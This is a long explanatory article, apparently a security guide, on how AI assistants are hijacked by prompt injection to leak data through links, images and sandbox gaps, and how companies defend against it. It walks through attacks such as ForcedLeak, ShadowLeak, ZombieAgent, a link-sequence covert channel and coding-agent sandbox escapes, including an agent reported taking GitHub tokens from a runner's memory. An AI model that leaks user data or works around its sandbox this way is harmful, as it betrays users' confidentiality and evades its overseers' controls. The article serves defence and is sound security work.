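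In April 2026 PromptArmor told OpenAI about another attack that used Google's forms. A malicious email could make Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office tasks, submit the contents of other emails to a form through an image. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, according to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*. It is not clear whether Codex had an allow-list, but one that included Google Docs would not have stopped the attack.

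### Knowing the owner is not enough

ForcedLeak resulted from a failure to keep track of who owned a domain. Ownership is fairly easy to check, because registrations have expiry dates and a company can set a reminder to renew them.

Checking who owned each domain would not have helped Microsoft or Superhuman, because Microsoft did own the Teams domain and Google did own the Google Docs domain. The problem was that a service on the Teams domain forwarded requests to an address the attacker chose, and a service on the Google Docs domain stored the contents of requests where the attacker could read them. To list a whole domain safely, a company would have to know that no service on it does either of these things, and check again whenever the owner added a service.

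Preventing attackers from receiving data through an allowed domain is difficult even for a company's own domains, as EchoLeak showed, and close to impossible for those of a large provider that rents space to the public. Rehberger found two domains that ChatGPT treated as safe even though he could read server logs there. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could use this gap to collect a user's chat history and saved memories. OpenAI strengthened its check around August 2025.

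A safer entry would be a server that the company runs only for images. It would deliver fixed files, fetch nothing from elsewhere and keep its logs private. Reddy and Gujral similarly recommend listing only the company's own sites that the application needs, without asterisks. The drawback is that answers can no longer show pictures directly from other websites.

### Salesforce's Trusted URLs

Salesforce began enforcing a feature called Trusted URLs for its AI agents on 8 September 2025, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. An administrator must now approve every outside site that an agent may link to or load from. Salesforce's own addresses work by default.

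According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, Salesforce replaces any unapproved address in an Agentforce chat answer with a redaction notice before showing the answer. This applies to links as well as images, so it covers clicks, which the CSP doesn't. On the same settings page, administrators can also set the CSP for each approved site, for example to allow links to a supplier's website but block images from it. PromptArmor recommends blocking images from every approved site that doesn't need to supply them.

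The feature moves much of the judgement about which sites to trust from Salesforce to its customers' administrators. They know which sites their staff need, but few will know what every service on those sites can do. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add their outside data sources, and its sample entry is the Google Docs domain. A company that keeps its files with Google would naturally add that domain, but Superhuman trusted it too, so the separate setting for images is important.

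Approving a site also applies throughout the company's Salesforce system, not just to the agents, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Administrators can use asterisks as wildcards to cover several addresses with one entry, but PromptArmor warns against patterns that include sites where the public can post material.

Trusted URLs can block legitimate links. On Salesforce's Trailhead community site, one user complained that Agentforce was redacting links to their own help articles, even after they had added all the relevant domains. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but if approved links keep disappearing, administrators may be tempted to approve too many domains.

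The redaction protects only displayed answers. PromptArmor points out that Agentforce's tools need other safeguards, such as human approval.

### Keeping a list in order

Long lists are hard to maintain, even for a company with Microsoft's resources. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Rehberger reported in October 2025. Copilot could show a preview of a web page inside a chat. Microsoft removed ordinary image elements from these previews, but they could still load fonts, which the CSP restricted less than images. A hijacked Copilot could leak an email through the address of a font. Microsoft completed the fix on 5 March 2026, almost five months after the report.

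Rehberger also found that the CSP varied with the page displaying Copilot, so Excel Online, for example, had different rules from SharePoint Online. The lists included test systems, and some entries contained what looked like employees' usernames, which suggested to him that individuals had added their own domains. He concluded that the CSP was not a reliable security boundary for Copilot. That seems fair for those lists, though a CSP with four entries had stopped his attack on Bing Chat.

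Kokatsu's *Piloting Edge Copilot* describes stricter arrangements for the Copilot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Its policy has separate lists of allowed sites for images, styles, media and some other types of resource, and restricts everything else to the page's own site. An overlooked type, such as fonts, therefore gets the strictest rule. The page that contains Copilot also requires it to have a minimum CSP, which limits how far the rules can vary.

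These cases suggest some routine work for whoever maintains a list. Each entry needs a named person who can explain why it is there and a date for its next review. Test systems should have their own list. When a company stops using a domain, it should delete the entry before it lets the registration lapse. Someone also has to check whether each listed service can forward or store what it receives, which requires help from the people who run it. This work is easier with a list of four entries than with one of 43.

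A company that cannot keep up with this work can do without outside images. Administrators of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, can turn off images and clickable links in the assistants' answers. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* gives the risk of exfiltration as the reason for the setting.

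## Checking links before the assistant opens them

Turning off images and links in the displayed answer doesn't restrict the assistant's own browsing. When the office manager's assistant looks up a supplier, a server requests the page, so the image rules in the manager's browser don't apply. A link filter has to check the address after the model writes the tool call and before the server sends the request.

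Besides domain allow-lists and provenance rules, companies use index rules. These permit addresses that a web crawler (a program that finds and records web pages) has already found on the public web.

### Two links and three rules

Suppose the manager pastes the address of a supplier's public price list into the chat and asks the assistant to compare it with an invoice:

`supplier.example/prices`

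An attacker's email then hijacks the assistant, which writes a new address with text from another email at the end:

`attacker.example/collect?data=<something private>`

| Rule | What it checks | The price list | The new address | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain allow-list | The site's name | Opens if the company listed the supplier | Fails, unless the attacker can use a listed site | Listed sites that forward or record requests |
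| Provenance rule | Where the address came from | Opens because the manager pasted it | Fails | Approved places that contain an attacker's links |
| Public index | The whole address | Opens if the crawler has found it | Fails, or needs the manager's approval | Choices among indexed addresses |

The domain list ignores everything after the domain name, so it cannot distinguish a public page from an address on the same site that contains stolen text. The other two rules compare the whole address. The address with the stolen text did not exist until the model wrote it, so it fails both rules even on a trusted site.

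The price list can also fail these checks. Perhaps nobody thought to add this supplier to the allowlist, or the supplier published the page only this morning, before the crawler reached it. If the address had appeared only in the supplier's email, whether it passed the provenance rule would depend on whether the designer had approved email as a source.

### Listed sites that forward or record requests

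The list of sites an assistant may browse usually has to be much longer than the list of sites it may load images from. An email application might need images from four sites, but someone comparing suppliers may want to read hundreds. Each site added to the list is another place where a stranger could receive a request.

Redirects are one way to get past a link filter. Websites use them to keep old links working or to send visitors to a sign-in page. The site returns a new address instead of a page, and the software that made the request normally goes there automatically. On some sites, whoever writes the link can choose the destination, a weakness known as an open redirect. If the filter checks only the first address, a hijacked assistant can start on a trusted site and end up delivering its data to the attacker's site. OpenAI gives this as one reason for not relying on lists of trusted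 sites.

Open redirects occur even on AI companies' websites. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes a three-step attack that used one on claude.com and could take a user's private conversations. The redirect helped disguise a link that a person clicked, but a filter that trusted claude.com by name would have allowed the link too. The blogger dyb reports in *The Read-Only Lie* that Anthropic has fixed the redirect.

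The remedy is to check every new address before following it. Anthropic does this in Managed Agents, its service for running other developers' agents. Since 20 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), an address reached by a redirect must pass both the customer organisation's domain list and the individual agent's list.

Checking redirects doesn't help if the listed site itself shows the data to the attacker. The browser tool in Antigravity, Google's programming environment, could by default open only the sites on a list. In November 2025 PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in which a web page posing as a technical guide hijacked the assistant. The assistant collected cloud passwords and code from the user's project and put them in an address on one of the listed sites. That site was a public request-logging service, as Willison explains in *45 posts tagged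 “exfiltration-attacks”* (2026). Developers test software with such services, where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it.

Google's list rested on the assumption that sites useful to programmers were also safe to send requests to. When Willison wrote about the attack, Google had already listed data theft through the browser agent on its known issues page and was working on a fix. Anthropic had a similar problem with its programming assistant, Claude Code, which by default approved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Dyb records that Anthropic removed Hugging Face from the approved sites in June 2026 after a report that it could be used to send data out.

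The entries can also be misread. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool Claude uses to read web pages, an entry for `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com` and every other subdomain. A developer can narrow it to one part of a site, such as `example.com/blog`. But Managed Agents has another setting, `allowed_hosts`, in which `example.com` covers only that exact name. Since October, `allowed_hosts` has also applied to the web tools, so a developer has to remember which rule each list follows.

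Anthropic also warns that letters from different alphabets can look identical. The Cyrillic "а" resembles the Latin "a", so two domain names that look the same on screen can belong to different people. Anthropic recommends using plain Latin characters in the lists and checking them regularly for unusual characters.

### Addresses that the model cannot invent

Anthropic's `web_fetch` tool also restricts where addresses can come from. Anthropic says Claude "is not allowed to dynamically construct URLs". Ordinary software enforces this by checking whether the requested address already appears in the conversation. If it doesn't, the tool returns an error and sends nothing to the site, even if an injection has led Claude to request that address.

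According to the documentation in June 2026, an address could come from the user's messages, the results of the developer's own tools, search results or pages that `web_fetch` had already read. Addresses produced by code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers did not count. Otherwise the model could have written an address with a program and then treated the output as something it had read.

The rule impressed Willison when Anthropic introduced the tool in September 2025. He tried it in the Claude app, and Claude could not open an address it had made up. One informal test is limited evidence, but a fixed rule should produce this result, and the rule blocks the most common kind of leak.

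Willison also saw a weakness in the phrase "user messages". The software treats whatever the application sends in the user's part of the conversation as a user message, and many applications paste other people's text there. If an application pasted in a stranger's email, a link in that email would count as the user's own. The attacker could not have known the mailbox's contents when writing the link, so opening it once would reveal little. The risk grows if the attacker can supply many links and influence which ones the assistant opens.

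Anthropic tells developers that some risk remains, and recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out a mailbox assistant, which reads strangers' emails alongside confidential ones. Anthropic suggests that developers concerned about leaks use a domain list, cap the number of requests or turn the tool off. There is no default cap, but the tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data each request can carry.

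### The gap in July 2026

The researcher Ayush Paul found that an attacker could completely control one of the approved sources of links, because Claude could open any link on a page it had already fetched. Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, with instructions that led Claude through a series of the site's links. Each link had appeared on an earlier page, as the rule required. The choice of links depended on the information Claude had about the user, so the site's owner could recover that information from the record of visits.

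Willison (2026) reported on 15 July that the attack obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Claude keeps memories of past conversations and could access them while browsing. Dyb adds that the user had never stated their home city. Claude had inferred it from the name of a school hackathon, so reading the saved memories would not necessarily have shown the user what was at risk. The site showed the malicious text only to Claude, so a person checking it would have seen an ordinary coffee shop website.

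Anthropic had assumed that an address taken from a page could not contain private information, because the model had not written it. That was true of each address on its own, but the sequence of visits depended on the private information. Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and did not pay him a reward. It fixed the problem by stopping `web_fetch` from following links in the pages it fetches.

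This fix restricts ordinary reading more than it might seem to, because many websites spread their content over several pages and technical manuals depend heavily on links. Under the new rule, Claude can read the first page of a manual, but it needs the user or the search tool to supply the address of the next one. Dyb suggests following links only on sites that the user has named in that conversation. That would restore most ordinary reading but add a step for the user. It would still expose a user who named a malicious site, or a site where strangers can post links.

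### What Anthropic's rule permits now

Anthropic evidently did not make the July change in every version of the tool. According to its developer documentation in August 2026, the tool could still open addresses from earlier fetch results. Managed Agents gained a provenance rule only on 7 October, and the release notes state that this rule allows links found in pages the tool returned earlier. A developer's agent may therefore still be able to follow links in the way that Anthropic prevented in its own chat application.

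In another respect the October rule is stricter than the June documentation, because it doesn't accept addresses from attached documents, the agent's standing instructions or tools that connect the agent to outside services. If the office manager's assistant ran on Managed Agents and read the mailbox through such a tool, it could not open a link in a supplier's email until the manager sent the link in a message. This is inconvenient, but it excludes every link an attacker puts in an email.

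Newer Anthropic documentation mentions a `url_sources` setting that can exclude some sources of addresses. It also says that the tool blocks addresses that seem to contain credentials the user did not supply. This check could catch a stolen password or key, which often has a recognisable format. It would have been little help against Paul's attack, because a city's name looks like an ordinary part of an address.

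Anthropic does not explain why the versions differ. One plausible reason is that developers build research agents that would be much less useful if they could not follow links. Following links carries little risk if the agent has no private data, but this is not true if it also reads a mailbox, and the developer of such an agent has to know that the default may be too loose.

### From url_safe to a public index

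OpenAI adopted its index rule after several narrower fixes. Rehberger reported ChatGPT's image leak by email in early 2023, when the company had no reward programme for such reports, and he found little interest in fixing it. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check called `url_safe`. According to Embrace The Red, the macOS and iOS apps did not have this check. Rehberger worked out some of the check's hidden rules and presented ways around them at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024.

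Another gap in `url_safe` was that it trusted domains that exposed chat histories and memories in 2025. ChatGPT put both in its system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. Embrace The Red explains that a malicious website or PDF could therefore make the model leak them without searching for them first.

The security company Radware found two further attacks, this time on ChatGPT's tools. The first, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT send out private information from Gmail. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability*, Radware's researchers thought the same technique could take contracts, meeting notes or customer records from services such as Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint.

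OpenAI's fix restricted the addresses ChatGPT could open but still allowed very small variations. OpenAI apparently assumed that such a small change could not carry anything worth stealing. Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, showed that a long series of small changes could. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report from January 2026, OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them.

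### How the index check works

OpenAI described the index check on 28 January 2026. It reasoned that an address already public on the web, independently of anyone's conversation, is much less likely to contain a particular user's private data. The check has three steps.

First, a crawler explores public pages, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds in an index. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. If it also collected addresses from chats, an address containing a user's secrets could enter the index and later be treated as public.

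When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in the index. Matching only the site's name or most of the address isn't enough. If the model adds even one word to a public address, the result counts as a different address, which the crawler has probably never seen.

If the address matches, ChatGPT can open the page or show the image without asking. If it doesn't match, the software either tells the assistant to try a different website or warns the user before opening the link. Addresses that the user types into the chat are an exception. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats these as safe for the rest of that chat, so OpenAI's design also includes a small provenance rule.

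Requiring an exact match excludes many harmless pages. A delivery company may create a separate tracking page for each parcel, and a library catalogue creates a new address for each search, so a crawler would miss most of these pages. OpenAI accepts this so that the rule can depend on the address rather than the site's reputation. A redirect or logging service on a famous domain is much less useful to an attacker if the assistant can open only addresses that existed before the conversation.

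OpenAI aims only to prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. That wording excludes both leaks that the user approves after a warning and data sent by other means, such as an email or an uploaded file.

OpenAI acknowledges another limit in the companion paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to Embrace The Red, a hijacked assistant can still reveal information by choosing among addresses already in the index. A person with a large website probably has many indexed pages. Rehberger described this possibility in 2023 and considers the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution.

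*The Framing Gap* (2026) provides some outside evidence that ChatGPT as a whole resists these attacks. It tested whether external content could make an assistant disclose a secret that its instructions told it to protect. None of 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product succeeded, while attacks on the model through OpenAI's programming interface succeeded up to 100% of the time. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they did not attribute the difference to the link check or to anything else. If the trials were independent, the ChatGPT result would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

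### What a choice among links reveals

Paul's attack and the limit in OpenAI's paper both arise because an assistant's choice of which page to open can reveal private information. Suppose an assistant is allowed to open only two harmless public pages. If it opens the first when the user has a meeting on Friday and the second otherwise, the owner of the pages learns whether there is a meeting, even though neither address contains anything about the user's calendar.

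Dyb connects this to covert channels, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A covert channel is a way of passing information through something not designed for communication. A filter that examines one address at a time finds nothing wrong because both the visit and the page are legitimate.

Information theory gives an upper limit on the leak. If an assistant can choose among *N* addresses and makes *k* requests, the sequence of addresses can reveal at most

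*k* × log₂ *N* bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Five requests among 1,000 permitted pages could reveal about 50 bits. By comparison, if the model could write its own address of 250 characters, with 64 possible characters in each position, a single request could carry 1,500 bits. Restricting the assistant to existing addresses therefore reduces the flow a great deal. But about 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, so a small leak can still matter. The restriction does much more to protect a long contract than to protect a name.

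The formula also implies that limiting requests is more effective than limiting permitted addresses. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of addresses, going from 1,000 pages to 100 cuts it by only a third, while halving the number of requests halves it. A cap on requests is therefore valuable even though it looks crude, but Anthropic sets no default cap and leaves this to the developer. However, a research task may legitimately need dozens of pages, and dyb estimates that Paul's attack needed only about 30 requests.

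A monitor could look for suspicious series of visits to one site. Dyb considers this worthwhile but expects false alarms, because reading a manual page by page can look much the same. The timing and order of requests can also carry information, so checking addresses alone cannot remove the channel entirely. A gateway that prevented the model from choosing any part of an address would come closer, but the assistant could then hardly browse.

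### Fewer repeat visits and wider use

Rehberger proposes two ways to make a slow leak harder for an attacker who needs to reuse a small set of addresses. The assistant could cache each page, meaning it keeps a copy for a few minutes and uses that if it needs the page again. The site's owner would then see only the first visit. Alternatively, the software could refuse to open the same full address twice in one session.

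Neither measure would inconvenience an honest user much, except on pages that change quickly, such as live prices. Anthropic's tool already caches pages by default, though the company gives speed as the reason, and developers can turn caching off. Rehberger says these measures would still allow limited leaks, since an attacker with enough indexed pages has less need to use the same page twice. He had not tested whether ChatGPT already used them.

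He worries more that developers will not use the index check everywhere. A large company has many teams, and one building a new feature may not know the check exists. The macOS and iOS apps without `url_safe` are a precedent. ZombieAgent may be another. Rehberger had noticed stronger link checks in ChatGPT around August 2025, but links from emails apparently still followed a looser rule.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that the check, which it calls Safe Url, also covered navigation and bookmarks in its browser, Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations. For small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs for a user, a sandbox instead detects unexpected communications and asks for consent. The coverage is broad, but someone has to connect each new feature to one of these systems.

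Other companies may not have an equivalent check. Elon Musk's assistant Grok was still sending users' personal data to an attacker's address in August 2026, although a researcher had reported the flaw in June, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

### Asking the user

When an address fails the index check, OpenAI sometimes shows the user a warning titled "Check this link is safe" and leaves the decision to them. The warning says that OpenAI could not verify the link and that opening it may share data from the conversation with another site. It shows the address, with options to copy or open it. OpenAI advises users who notice something odd to ask for a different source or a summary instead.

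A warning like this can stop a leak that would otherwise happen in the background, while still letting people open harmless pages that the crawler has missed. It becomes less useful if it appears too often. OpenAI argues that strict domain lists produce so many false alarms that they can "train people to click through prompts without thinking". An index of public pages should produce fewer false alarms, but people who work with many unindexed pages could still develop the same habit.

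Suppose a user sees two warnings a day, and one warning in 1,000 is about a real attack. The user would see a real one about every 16 months, after clicking through hundreds of false alarms. It would be unreasonable to blame the user for missing it.

The user also has to judge the address, and the addresses most likely to need a warning, such as parcel-tracking pages that no crawler has seen, are often the hardest to check by eye. According to OpenAI's March description, Safe Url can show the user the information that the assistant would send. This is more promising because most people can decide whether they want, for example, their home address sent to another company.

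Refusing to open a link without asking the user avoids the problem of users approving warnings out of habit. Often little is lost, because the assistant can find the same information on another page. Refusal makes particular sense for images and other files that load in the background, since users rarely care about any one of them. A warning is more justified for a page that the user specifically requested, although an address that the user typed should already pass the check.

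Anthropic's tool works more like a refusal. It returns an error to Claude, which can open the address only after the user or developer supplies it in a message. Pasting an address takes more effort than clicking "open" and is harder to do absent-mindedly. A hijacked assistant can still manipulate the user into pasting a link by inventing a good reason.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people who would rather lose some features than rely on these decisions. It first mentioned the mode in February 2026, and by July it was rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. On a help page that Willison quotes, OpenAI says the mode is meant to prevent "the final stage of data exfiltration" by limiting outbound network requests.

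The mode thus acts after an injection has reached the model. A malicious email could still distort a summary, but the assistant would have fewer ways to send the mailbox's contents elsewhere. Anti-Abuse reports that the setting is optional and that it disables or limits some features that use the internet or outside services. A lawyer who wants help with confidential documents might hardly miss those features. The office manager would have a harder choice, because the assistant needs to look up suppliers as well as read email.

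## Sandboxing files, commands and credentials

A link filter does not check the programs an assistant runs. Without a sandbox, even the short program that adds up the office manager's invoices could read every file the manager can read, including saved passwords, and send them out.

### What a sandbox intercepts

To read a disk or start another program, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox attaches rules to the program, and the kernel or another trusted program checks the request against those rules before acting on it.

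Read rules protect private files, while write rules protect files from damage and prevent a program from changing a settings file to give itself more access later. Both have to cover child processes, the programs that a program starts, because a hijacked assistant could otherwise avoid every restriction by starting a second program.

Local services, which run in the background and do work for other programs on the same computer, are easier to overlook. Docker, which developers use to run containers, accepts requests through a local connection called a socket and carries them out with its own permissions, which are often very broad. A sandboxed program that can reach such a service may get it to open a file that the sandbox would have blocked, which makes the service a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

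The checks also need to be separate from the software that reads strangers' text. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on the user's own computer and accept add-ons from third parties. All four controlled file access and processed input at the same privilege level, so an attacker who took over the input processing could also interfere with the file checks.

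### What the sandbox shares with the host

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The lightest kind runs the program on the user's own system but limits what it can reach, using operating system restrictions such as bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. A container gives the program its own view of the files, processes and network, but still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Google's gVisor is between containers and virtual machines, because it handles most system calls itself and passes few to the host's kernel.

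Sharing a kernel is risky because a flaw in it could let a program escape its restrictions. More separation usually means more work for the user. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give these approximate start-up times:

| Type | Shared with the host | Start-up time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions (bubblewrap) | Kernel, installed programs and permitted files | 30 ms | Some tools don't work inside |
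| Container (Docker) | Kernel and any folders the user connects | 300 ms | A separate set of system files to build and update |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, and connected folders | 200 ms | Slower system calls and some incompatible tools |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | Hardware, the software that divides it up, and connected folders | 100 ms | A second operating system to set up and maintain |

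The virtual machine starts faster than the container here because Firecracker leaves out most of the hardware that an ordinary virtual machine simulates. Anthropic puts Firecracker's memory overhead at less than 5 MiB. The effort of setup is a larger drawback. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates it as minimal or low for operating-system restrictions, medium to high for containers and high for virtual machines.

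The type of sandbox is an imperfect guide to its strength. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products on one Linux server with their default settings. They counted how many of 14 openings, all used in past attacks on kernels or containers, a program could reach from inside each sandbox. The count was five for gVisor, seven for E2B, which uses Firecracker virtual machines, and 11 for Daytona, which uses containers. The other two virtual-machine products did no better than Daytona, with 11 and 12.

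Reaching an opening doesn't mean an attack would succeed, and a program in a virtual machine may only be reaching that machine's own kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore don't rank the products overall. They found a clearer difference in updates. The developers of the underlying isolation software generally had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but some products still used versions more than a year old. A company choosing a sandbox might learn more by asking how soon the product receives fixes than by asking what type of sandbox it is.

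In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) used a test called SandboxEscapeBench and found that capable models can exploit known weaknesses in badly configured containers.

### Claude Code's limits

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for the shell commands that Claude runs. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026, the sandbox is off by default. It works on macOS and Linux, and on Windows only through Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

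Once a developer turns on the sandbox, commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the developer has added, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys. Developers can block particular files, although Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to block. Programming tools need broad read access because they load files from many parts of the system. The same access means that a hijacked assistant can usually find a developer's secrets, even if network restrictions prevent it from sending them anywhere.

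Some files inside the project folder stay protected. A command cannot change Claude Code's settings, the startup files a shell runs when it opens, or the parts of Git that can trigger other programs. (Git is the system most programmers use to record versions of their work.) Without this protection, a command could grant itself permissions or arrange for something to run later outside the sandbox. A project's settings can't turn the protection off, which is sensible because a stranger may have written them.

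Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, and local MCP servers, which connect the assistant to other services, also run outside it, with the developer's full access.

Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands, while permission rules govern its built-in tools. Claude Code checks these rules before a tool runs, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the developer. The two systems can differ in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if a developer puts a password file on the sandbox's `denyRead` list, shell commands can't read it, but Claude's Read tool still can unless a permission rule also blocks it.

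Permission rules also apply to shell commands, but they check a command's text before it runs. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command is running, so the limits hold even if the command does more than its name suggests.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If the computer lacks software that the sandbox needs, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In the ordinary manual mode, the developer has to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. Retrying outside helps when a tool is incompatible with the sandbox, but a hijacked assistant could also ask to run a command there. An organisation that depends on the sandbox can prevent both by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

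Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate program called the sandbox runtime, so that the limits on shell commands also apply to the file tools, hooks and MCP servers.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in the company's internal use. Anthropic does not state how many people or commands the figure covers, and it gives no figure for attacks stopped.

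The figure measures convenience. Claude Code has two sandbox modes with the same limits on files and networks. One approves most sandboxed commands automatically, and the other keeps the usual prompts, so a developer could have all of the sandbox's protection and still see as many prompts as before. Most of the fall in prompts presumably comes from the automatic approval.

Fewer prompts could still improve security indirectly because, as with link warnings, a developer may look more carefully at eight requests than at 50. But nobody looks at the commands that run automatically, so mistakes in the sandbox's limits become more serious. The 84% figure cannot show which effect is larger.

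### Codex's defaults

OpenAI's Codex starts with its sandbox on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual setup for a version-controlled project lets Codex read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network, which is off by default. For folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode.

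| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at the start | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Project folder, a temporary folder and added folders | Project folder and temporary folders |
| The project's Git folder | Some settings and hooks protected | Entirely read-only |
| Windows, without the Linux subsystem | No sandbox | Sandbox available |
| If the sandbox cannot enforce its rules | Runs the command without it, unless the developer changes a setting | Refuses to run the command |

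Codex's defaults are safer, mainly because people rarely change defaults. However, Git has to write to its folder to record a new version, so the stricter Git rule means Codex needs approval for a step that programmers take many times a day.

The two products are more alike in what they leave unprotected. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a profile for developers who want to stop Codex from reading the rest of the disk, which implies that the ordinary profile allows it. The profiles also apply only to commands on the developer's machine, while MCP servers, connected apps and browser tools have their own controls. As with Claude Code, the sandbox settings alone don't show everything the assistant can reach.

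Both products have a setting that removes the restrictions. OpenAI calls its version `danger-full-access` and advises using it only when a developer intends to give that much access. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) likewise describes the limits as controlled by the user.

### Keeping secrets outside

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any credentials available in its environment, such as passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account. An assistant often needs such access, for instance to download a project from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the simplest way to provide it is to put the token in the sandbox.

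An attacker who steals a token can keep using it after the session ends, from another computer where the sandbox's rules don't apply, until somebody cancels it. If the token stays outside the sandbox, a hijacked assistant can misuse the account only through the connection the sandbox provides, and only during the session.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. Inside the sandbox, Git has a limited credential that only Anthropic's intermediary accepts. When Claude tries to send changes to GitHub, the intermediary checks the request, including whether it is for the permitted branch (a separate line of work within the project). It then adds the real token and forwards the request. A hijacked assistant could still put bad code on that branch, but it couldn't take the token or use it on the owner's other projects.

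When Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, it can do something similar for other services. The developer can mask a credential so that commands receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value in requests to approved sites. If the developer masks part of a file using a pattern that describes the secret, and the pattern matches nothing, the whole file stays readable by default. Anthropic suggests changing that default when the secret might be present in an unexpected form. Developers can also block a credential, which is safer but breaks any tool that needs it.

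OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password used to download software during setup, but the agent can't use that password if it needs it later in the task.

*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, November 2026) describes an agent that took GitHub tokens from the memory of a runner, a machine that carries out automated jobs, despite Codex's sandbox. Credentials kept on a different machine would not have been in that memory. Blocking access to the file that contains a token is weaker protection, because running programs may hold copies of the token.

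### Files that another program runs later

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, it claimed that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". In July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar Security described a general problem with such claims in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*. They reported seven flaws in the programming assistants Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. None of the flaws was in Claude Code.

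In almost every case the assistant could get around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or accept as safe. That program had the developer's full access, so a hijacked assistant could reach source code, login keys and cloud accounts through it.

Cohen and colleagues trace the flaws to four mistakes in design.

On macOS, Antigravity's sandbox used a block-list, which allowed every operation that wasn't explicitly forbidden. The list missed some dangerous features of the operating system, although its designers had assumed it covered them all. Cohen and colleagues recommend an allow-list instead, because people notice when a missing entry stops a tool from working, whereas a gap in a block-list can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

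Three flaws in Cursor and one in Antigravity involved project settings that act as code. Programming projects contain settings that tell other software how to build, test or open them, and some of these settings name a program to run. The sandboxes let the assistant edit the settings files because they were in the project folder, on the assumption that changes there could not affect the rest of the computer. But parts of the editor outside the sandbox read the files and acted on them. Cursor has fixed all three flaws, two of them in version 3.0.0.

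Codex identified certain commands by name and ran them without approval because they normally only display information. One of them, a Git command, could do much more with certain options. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a reward for it as a high-severity bug. A safer check covers the whole command, including its options and the settings it will load, but it is much harder to write and probably means more approval prompts for harmless commands.

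**Privileged local services.** Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach Docker's socket. Their sandboxes restricted the assistant but not the Docker service, which could carry out forbidden actions on the assistant's behalf. Cohen and colleagues list this flaw as fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI now warn developers about giving sandboxed commands access to the socket, though some projects need Docker for their tests.

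### Google's two downgrades

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it judged the flaws hard to exploit. For one flaw, it said an attacker would need to deceive the developer, or the developer would have to trust a project containing an indirect prompt injection. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw.

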